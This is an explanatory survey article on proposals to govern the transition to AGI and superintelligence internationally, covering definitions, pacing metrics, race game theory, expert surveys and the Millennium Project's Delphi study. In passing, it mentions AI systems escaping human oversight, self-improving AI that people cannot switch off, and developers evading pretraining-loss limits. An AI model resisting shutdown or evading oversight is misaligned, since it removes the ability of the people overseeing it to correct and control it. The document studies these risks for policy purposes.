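# International governance of the transition from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

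## What the transition means and why it is treated as an international problem

Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish three kinds of AI. Narrow AI handles a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) equals or exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) far exceeds it. The transition is the move from narrow AI to AGI and then to superintelligence. Researchers, former diplomats, companies and governments have proposed ways to govern it internationally, including a United Nations agency, national licences under international supervision, and treaties that would limit or halt the most advanced AI work.

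### Definitions that conflict

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn, distinguishes between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence throughout its work. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defined narrow AI broadly, including both tools that diagnose cancer and generative AI that answers questions and writes software. AGI, which the report said did not yet exist, would learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as people or better. Superintelligence would set its own goals and act outside human control and understanding.

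Editing its own code is a demanding condition. A system could do every office job in the world and still fall short of it, if its makers kept it from changing itself. The 2024 account of superintelligence is peculiar too, because it turns on loss of control. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* defines the term by ability alone, as AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. A hugely capable system that still obeyed people would be superintelligence for AI Frontiers and something less for the Millennium Project. (Neither meaning matches the "super intelligence" that US federal agencies must now write for AI of every kind, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.)

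Glenn's own usage has moved. In 2025 he chaired an expert panel for the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, an advisory group of former Assembly presidents with no power to decide for the UN. The panel's report, which the Millennium Project (2025) published, defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, and left code-editing out. Then came a briefing for the same council in May 2026, in which Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, split AGI into stages:

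- Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. "Some say we have achieved AGI" by this definition, the briefing notes.
- Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, each improvement helping with the next. Glenn thought this possible within two to five years, and warned that without regulation people might be unable to turn such a system off.
- Later AGI is the passage to a superintelligence beyond human control.

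In 2024 the Millennium Project used "AGI" for roughly what Glenn called "mid AGI" two years later. Anyone comparing forecasts or survey answers across those years has to allow for this change in terminology.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, adapting human psychological tests to ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models. He argues that generality is separate from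 level of skill, so the early language models were general even though they were clumsy, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed in September 2026, argues that even current models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. The Millennium Project therefore classes as narrow AI the same chatbots that Agüera y Arcas considers AGI.

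### What frontier models can do in December 2026

The most capable models now do research-level mathematics, operate computers and work through long tasks as agents. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Astra's performance was still uneven, and it scored 57.9%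 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the developer Anthropic, describes how AI also does part of the work of building its successors, which blurs the line between Glenn's early and middle stages.

### Why a law needs a test

At a press briefing before Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". After the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. By then, little depended on whether AGI had arrived, although an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had once used AGI as a trigger. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman said the word no longer had that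 role and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

A treaty that forbade states to build AGI without a licence would raise the same problem for governments as for the two companies. Officials would have to decide whether a given project needed a licence, preferably before it was finished, and officials in rival countries would have to reach the same answer. They would also have to agree on who has the final say. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines definitions of AGI partly on this question. Its entry on Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind framework that grades systems against percentiles of human performance, notes that a frontier laboratory wrote the framework and has an interest in how its own systems are rated, and that the framework provides for no outside verification or appeal.

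Capability tests measure what people worry about, but their scores depend on the set-up. Astra got 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether a legal limit at 80% covered the model would have depended on which software was used. Capability tests also come after the system has been built. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easier to estimate in advance, which is why it appeals to treaty drafters. However, better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

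Autonomy is a third candidate. According to Glenn's briefing, the head of Microsoft AI says a system should be shut down when it can, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Because all four conditions must hold together, a developer could easily escape the rule by keeping one person nominally in charge of purchases.

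In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a newer measure, pretraining loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Developers would commit not to go below a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, which is why a limit might matter. But OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, which makes comparison with other companies difficult. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also does not measure gains from the second stage of training, which teaches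 models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore keep improving its models in the second stage while holding its loss steady.

Developers could also deliberately evade a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme. It seems sensible to treat all these measures this way, because each has a gap that another partly covers, and a rule that relied on one number would encourage developers to optimise around it.

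### The case for international rules

Proponents of international rules start from the harm AGI could cause across borders. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* warns that an AGI deployed by one actor could affect everyone, in areas from financial stability to strategic deterrence. It adds that AGI, unlike nuclear energy and civil aviation, has no agreed regime of its own. The risks that Glenn's panel listed include cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, help with building biological and nuclear weapons, and systems that escape human oversight. Even a country with excellent domestic law would be exposed to all of these risks if a neighbour had no such law.

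A state that holds back may also lose its position. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes, and then disputes, the argument that if "we" do not build AGI, "they" will, and that this would be worse. The argument has had official backing. According to AI Frontiers, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 report to Congress. If the argument is right, no state will stop alone, and only an agreement among rivals could stop any of them.

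Such an agreement would also be hard to verify. Anthropic itself says that the public cannot observe what happens inside AI laboratories, and even invited outsiders face limits on what they can disclose. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR received high-level access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated reason was that the details could help other developers, and two rival states would have stronger reasons for secrecy.

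### Two states and two tables

A small game theory example makes the disagreement about racing precise. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are payoffs, meaning how good each outcome is for each state, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and end with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back has little value because each side gains by breaking it.

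Now suppose that a race endangers everybody, winner included, and subtract 2 from both states whenever either one races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (0 against −1). The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma.

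How much A must trust B before restraint is the better choice depends on the size of the shared loss. Leaving that loss aside, racing makes A better off by 1 than restraint, whatever B does. Restraint spares A the loss only if B restrains as well. If the loss is *L* and the probability that B restrains is *p*, restraint is better for A when *p* × *L* is greater than 1. With a loss of 2, A must think B more likely than not to restrain. With a loss of 5, any probability above 20% is enough, and with a loss below 1, no probability is high enough. Both states must also believe the loss would be large. If A puts it at 5 and B puts it at 0.5, B will race, and A, expecting this, will race as well.

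The dispute over international rules is therefore partly about which table is correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose the race, that it could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear, or that AI itself could win. The first table already includes losing to a rival, and the other two dangers would justify the second. The same paper contends that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a superintelligence race, which, if right, should raise American estimates of *p*. Game theory cannot determine the size of the loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by philosophers and game theorists, claims only that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is "a separate question", according to *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at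 KU Leuven.

The answer affects how a treaty should be designed. In the first table, a treaty would need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, and *The Manhattan Trap* questions whether any realistic commitment could do this when a state believes its survival is at stake. In the second, states mainly need assurance that the others are complying. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests they could get it, arguing that a superintelligence project would stand apart from civilian AI and the wider economy, so inspectors could recognise it. That separation looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies developing the most advanced AI also sell their models to the public.

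### The legal instruments

A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. Before the recent acceleration, Glenn estimated in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that an AGI treaty and a system to implement it might take ten or twenty years or more, far longer than the two to five years he now gives for mid AGI. One response to this slowness is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and institutions and leave detailed duties to later protocols. They did this for climate change with the UN convention of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. However, the first agreement may require states to do very little.

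A UN General Assembly resolution is quicker because it needs only a vote. It normally does not bind states, but it can set up UN bodies, order studies and show how much support an idea has.

Licensing means that nobody may develop or use a given system without a government's prior permission. In the Millennium Project's 2024 design, certification means that a UN agency would check each country's procedure for licensing nonmilitary AGI, while the country would still license the systems itself. This would limit national sovereignty less than a world licensing office would, but it leaves out military systems and depends on honest national regulators. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, such as through inspections, records of chip sales or monitoring of data centres.

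### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet run an international regime for AGI, so most of the evidence about what would work is indirect. Interviews and surveys show what informed people expect, but the results depend heavily on who answered. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's ratings and can revise their own, which can make their judgements more precise but not necessarily correct. Scenarios trace a chain of decisions to a good or bad outcome and may expose a missing step, but they do not show how likely that outcome is. Comparisons with bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency show what states have accepted before, though for technologies that may be easier to inspect. Draft treaties have to specify numbers and duties that can be left vague in a speech, and expert reports to the United Nations show which ideas reached diplomats. The most direct evidence of what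 governments will accept is what they have signed, legislated or refused, but it covers only a few years.

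## Interviews and surveys of AI experts

In December 2022 the Millennium Project began a study of how the world should govern the move from narrow AI to AGI. Its steering committee read articles, conference proceedings and online material, wrote 22 questions, and listed 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for this first phase. The Millennium Project published the experts' answers in August 2023 in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*. It later explained in *Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024) that the first phase was meant to "get all the AGI issues on the table" before a larger panel rated possible rules in a Delphi study.

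### Who answered

The figure of 55 overstates how many people the researchers spoke to. The Millennium Project counted "about 25" people interviewed and "another 30" documented in *AGI Global Governance Study*, a set of slides for a November 2023 planning meeting. Some contributors sent written answers. For others, staff collected statements from the internet. The Millennium Project did not consistently mark where each answer came from.

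The evidence of participation is weakest for the most famous people. Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog", so his entries come from published material. Elon Musk's longest entry links to online videos. Bill Gates has one unsourced paragraph, on why a pause would hurt "the good guys", and nothing indicates that he took part. Sundar Pichai of Google is among the 55 but has no answer under his name, while ChatGPT has two answers although it is not on the list.

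A news item about the study from the foresight network SAFN, *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), said that Musk, Altman and Gates "responded to 22 critical questions". But in the 2023 text, Altman appears under only two questions, Musk under three and Gates under one.

Some contributors also had ties to the study. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn are listed under the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund it, and Paul Werbos belonged to the team that ran it. These ties matter a good deal if readers treat the 55 contributors as an independent sample of expert opinion, but they do little harm if the aim is to gather ideas from informed people.

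### What they disagreed about

The questions fell into four groups: how AGI might originate or emerge by itself, what values it should have, how to govern it internationally, and how to control it. A final question covered anything missing. Contributors chose which questions to answer, so the coverage is uneven. Thirty-one have entries under the question on the path to AGI, and seven under the question on enforcing a UN convention.

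The experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive and how to build it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought it might come within a decade, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton would not rule out five years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected at least ten years before the missing ideas emerged and perhaps ten more before they worked at scale. Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford doctoral student, saw only a small gap between language models and AGI, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to abandon generative models.

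An anonymous contributor retired from the OECD explained why this technical disagreement matters for a treaty. If AGI needs a large increase in scale, governments would have to deal with only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. If better algorithms can produce it on computers like today's, governments would have to police a very large number of people.

The experts disagreed more about values. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had given up after ten years of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, and concluded, "We should stop." Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, considered alignment solved in theory, because chatbots can already describe what an ethical person would do. He thought the difficulty lay with the companies and governments that own the machines. Russell thought complete alignment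 was infeasible, but also unnecessary, because a system unsure of people's preferences would ask before doing anything risky and would let them switch it off.

Each of these views suggests a different institution. Russell's view could become a design standard that inspectors check. Goertzel's would focus on the owners. If Yudkowsky is right, a licensing office could not safely approve any application.

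Irakli Beridze, who heads an AI centre at the UN's crime research institute, wanted all the major AGI countries to negotiate at the UN, with companies taking part and a means of verification that everyone trusted. Gary Marcus of New York University favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because he feared that 193 jurisdictions would each make their own rules. Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat saw some good in such an agency but expected it to be much harder to set up than the IAEA had been. Atomic bombs already existed when states founded the IAEA, and they required rare materials, whereas AI is still changing, its methods circulate in papers and open-source models, and no clear line separates harmless AI from dangerous AI.

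Others objected to the whole idea. David Kelley of the AGI Lab wanted to remove all regulation of AI. A contributor from the Russian Academy of Science thought that no treaty could stop a race between countries, and that a "global" model could easily keep the current leader ahead. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted to regulate the uses of AI but not research, since research is how people would learn to align it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, was more hopeful that states could agree. He pointed out that the nuclear powers signed treaties during the Cold War, and he expected China to negotiate.

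Fewer people answered on enforcement than on any other topic, and their answers varied the most. A contributor at a Chinese foreign-policy institute proposed using Interpol and international criminal law, and Yudong Yang of Alibaba suggested inspections, fines and sanctions. Goertzel thought real worldwide control would take "1984-style fascist enforcement", which he opposed. The retired OECD contributor wanted a right to invade a country and replace its leaders if it was about to endanger humanity. None of the other six proposed force, but the study's press release listed possible "military capabilities" as a key finding.

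Interviews are usually weak evidence of how widely an opinion is held, because one striking answer can take up as much space in a report as a view that forty people share. They are good for finding issues that a questionnaire would have missed, such as the link between algorithms and the number of people to be policed.

### A survey that counted opinions

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society between 26 April and 8 May 2023 to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one experts (55.4%) replied, rating the statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

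The respondents agreed with nearly everything. The average score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The strongest support went to:

- assessing risks before deployment (1.9)
- testing for dangerous capabilities (1.9)
- audits of models by third parties (1.8)
- restrictions on how people may use a model (1.8)
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults (1.8)

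On each of these, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. The lowest scores went to notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful model (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting rival companies scrutinise one another (0.7). Notifying "affected parties" and notifying a government each scored 0.9.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised the scores. People can more easily support an audit when the statement doesn't specify who conducts it, what the auditor may see, or what happens after a failure. Wording seems to have lowered some scores too. Respondents gave 1.5 to adopting security standards but 1.0 to a similarly phrased statement about "enterprise risk management", to which a quarter answered "I don't know". The researchers also acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew when choosing experts, and that those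 who replied may have differed from those who did not.

The mix of employers also affects the result. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and they agreed with the statements more strongly overall than the academics did. But academics agreed more strongly with notifying a government before deployment, averaging 1.5 compared with 0.5 for company staff. With only 13 academics in the sample, that difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, a survey with more academics would have reported noticeably more support for involving the state.

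### Whether experts agree on international governance

In the Millennium Project's press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), Glenn called for a UN convention and a UN agency on AGI. The release also changed a remark by one of the experts, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He had said that "next token prediction", the method by which language models learn, could surpass human intelligence, but the release quotes him as saying that "the next advance" could.

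A month later, two futures researchers presented the same answers to a Finnish discussion group organised by an adviser to the parliament's Committee for the Future. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) devoted a slide to a "message from many of the respondents" that "AGI development itself should not be regulated". Another slide set out a draft Finnish proposal to the UN, which cited the same experts and called it "highly important" to launch a UN agency for AGI. Readers could draw both conclusions because nobody had counted how many experts held each view.

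By a rough count that reads the answers generously, nine of the fifteen contributors with entries under the options for governing AGI's emergence favour some international body, agreement or framework. But all fifteen had chosen to answer that question, and its wording invited suggestions for "successful governance". The question on enforcement went further and assumed there would be a UN convention. Glenn's paper, which supplied the study's sample list of governance models, had already argued that the world would need a global system. The Finnish group saw another source of bias in the contributors, who were overwhelmingly men and mostly from the United States or China, and wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently.

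All 50 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues concerned the conduct of companies, so the survey cannot show whether experts support international governance. The closest statement, that companies should register large training runs with an "appropriate state actor", scored 1.1. The researchers deliberately did not specify which state, which is the main question for a treaty. The evidence therefore shows strong support in 2023 for testing AI before release among people who worked on AI safety and governance, and that many prominent people wanted international rules while some firmly did not. Neither study counted how many AI experts see a need for international governance, so neither supports the claim that they agree on it as a group.

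### When AGI might arrive

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed large groups of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when they expected AGI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how AI Impacts turned their answers into a forecast. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within ten years. The analysts fitted a curve through each person's three points and then combined the curves. Both steps take judgement, because many curves pass close to the same three points, and the mean of the curves can differ from the median.

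*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents in 2023 put the probability at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Those dates are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Most of the gap of nearly seventy years must come from how respondents reacted to the wording.

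The newest large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. It surveys members of the public, "superforecasters" who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts, many of whom don't build AI. The 277 experts in one early round, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

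*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that LEAP collected in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on the market had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

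The condition is easy to overlook. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the plain probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. By 2065 it is 60%. Even odds therefore fall somewhere between those years, and not in 2050 itself. (This treats the medians from two questions as if one person had given both, so it is only approximate.)

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
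|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | AGI as defined on the forecasting site Metaculus | 25% by 2048 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | "General AI" | July 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
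| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |

The Metaculus date is the earliest, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons to think it could be too early or too late. Metaculus's definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet than a definition based on office work, but it leaves out the ability to complete long projects, which makes it easier. The people who forecast on Metaculus also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

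LEAP's first report misreported a result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. If every forecaster were certain that 23% of panellists would choose it, they would all answer 23%, even though none expected the panel as a whole to choose it. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake had already spread, for example to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, which describes experts as "putting 23% odds" on rapid progress.

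A major advantage of the panel is that it can ask the same people the same question again. In 2025 and 2026 it asked where AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who replied cannot explain these increases, though it might explain a difference between two of AI Impacts' surveys.

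### How the forecasts have fared

So far AI has mostly advanced faster than these groups expected. LEAP asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred before the survey closed.

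Experts also appear to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. AIgazine reported that they gave a 20% chance for 2030. In 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. A single event cannot refute a 20% forecast, but together with the METR result and the earlier milestones that 80,000 Hours found arriving ahead of schedule, it suggests that the panels tend to underestimate what AI can do.

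It is less clear that the experts' dates for AGI are too late. LEAP's definition requires an affordable product that excels in every desk occupation, and success at proofs and programming may be weak evidence of progress in the occupations where AI advances most slowly. Informed forecasters also have not moved steadily in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who publish precise dates and revise them. They moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, but almost all the movement in 2025 was towards later ones. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. A ten-year treaty negotiation would have to continue through several such swings in opinion.

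### How dangerous AI might be

The wording of survey questions affects experts' answers about danger as much as their answers about dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology cites an older version of this statistic in the Millennium Project's expert answers, where he says that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of extinction from failure to control AI. That figure can only refer to half of the researchers who answered the survey.

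LEAP asked about danger in May and June 2026, and the institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked for separate forecasts for two worlds. In the "slow" one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in both mental and physical work. The median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

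| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a fivefold increase in risk. That is about right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists explained the increase by saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one. This disagreement matters for international rules because a treaty can wait for evidence if smaller disasters come first and governments heed them, but states have to agree beforehand if the first serious failure may also be the worst.

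The panel expected AI to cause harm that would serve as a warning. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both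 models. The forecast is therefore still open, but the US government had shown that it would cut off foreigners' access to a frontier model without any international agreement.

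## The 2023 Delphi study of rules for governing AGI

For the second phase of its study, the Millennium Project turned the experts' answers into 41 possible rules and five models of global governance. It then asked a larger and more varied group to rate them in a Real-Time Delphi, and published the results in April 2024.

### From rounds to real time

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method because the loudest expert in a meeting often prevails over the one with the best argument. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) explains the classic version with a survey about when people will land on Mars. In the first round, each expert names a date. In the second, the researchers show everyone the range and ask those with extreme answers to reconsider or give reasons. Someone who expects a late landing might write that robots can do everything astronauts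 can. In the third, all the experts see these reasons, without names, and may rebut them or change their dates. A fourth round collects the final estimates. Even three rounds take three or four months.

A Real-Time Delphi runs continuously instead of in rounds. Participants answer on a website, where they see the group's results so far and the reasons others have given, and they can come back to change their answers until the survey closes. This is quicker, but participants no longer react to the same information. Steiner points out in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* that what each person sees depends on when they take part. Someone who answers on the first day sees almost no other responses and may never return to read the later ones.

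Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, compared the two versions by randomly assigning 222 parents, healthcare workers and researchers to one or the other. They asked participants which outcomes doctors should measure in trials of treatments for a brain condition in newborns. In the real-time version 83% finished, compared with 54% in the three-round version. But most real-time participants never changed a score, and among those who did, people who joined later ended up closer to the group average. The two groups prioritised 26 of the 92 outcomes differently. Some of that difference must be due to chance, since the groups contained different people, but it is a good reason not to put much weight on small differences in a Delphi's results.

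The AGI report gives final ratings and a selection of comments, but not the number of participants who returned to the questionnaire or changed their minds. If they behaved like those in the medical trial, the study was closer to an ordinary survey with visible comments than to a debate.

### Who took part

The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, 229 gave at least one answer and 113 gave none. The last two numbers add up to 342, not 338, so at least one of these three figures must be wrong. If 338 and 113 are right, 225 people answered. Either way, about a third of those who signed in gave no answers.

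The Millennium Project recruited participants through its national branches, which it calls nodes, and its other contacts. It wanted politicians, diplomats, international lawyers, ethicists and futurists as well as AI experts. It also posted an open invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), which included the sign-in code and a statement that readers had "been recommended". Someone copied the emailed version to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance Real-Time*.

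Gordon calls the choice of participants the key to a successful Delphi and warns that finding experts through other experts can produce cliques. This panel drew heavily on people connected to the Millennium Project. Six of the people listed in the report gave the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation, including Glenn and Gordon himself, a pioneer of the real-time method. At least five participants, including Stuart Russell, had contributed to the earlier interviews. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though participants could ask not to be named.

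Men made up 76% of those who stated their gender. The group was 39% European, 22% North American, 19% Latin American, 17% Asian and 3% African. These regional shares are consistent with a total of about 306 people, so they probably include many who signed in without answering.

Participants also received different definitions of AGI. The website described an AI that devises new strategies for new problems at least as well as people do. The emailed version added that it "has agency and acts as if it were conscious". The definition in the final report required AGI to edit its own code, which neither invitation had mentioned. Participants who pictured a conscious machine might reasonably disagree with those who pictured a very good problem-solver about whether AGI needs "compassionate capability", one of the 41 items they rated.

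Later accounts made the panel sound larger. The Millennium Project's current page about the study says that 335 "futurists, diplomats, and a range of AGI experts" assessed the rules, and *Future AI* (2026), its page for the collected results, gives the same number. That is close to the number of sign-ins, so it includes onlookers who did not answer. In August 2025 De Gruyter published the first two phases as Glenn's book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The publisher's description puts the panel's members in 47 countries, perhaps because it counts only those who answered. It also credits the book's contents to "300 AGI experts", although the Millennium Project had deliberately recruited many people who were not AGI experts because a treaty also needs lawyers and diplomats.

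### How the proposed system would work

Suppose a company in Brazil has built an AGI and wants to sell it. In an initial audit, the company would have to prove that the system is safe and follows recognised values, such as those published by UNESCO and the OECD. Auditors would also check the training material for bias. Brazil's regulator would then decide whether to grant a licence, after examining matters such as security, staff vetting and the off-switch. A UN AGI agency would certify Brazil's licensing procedure.

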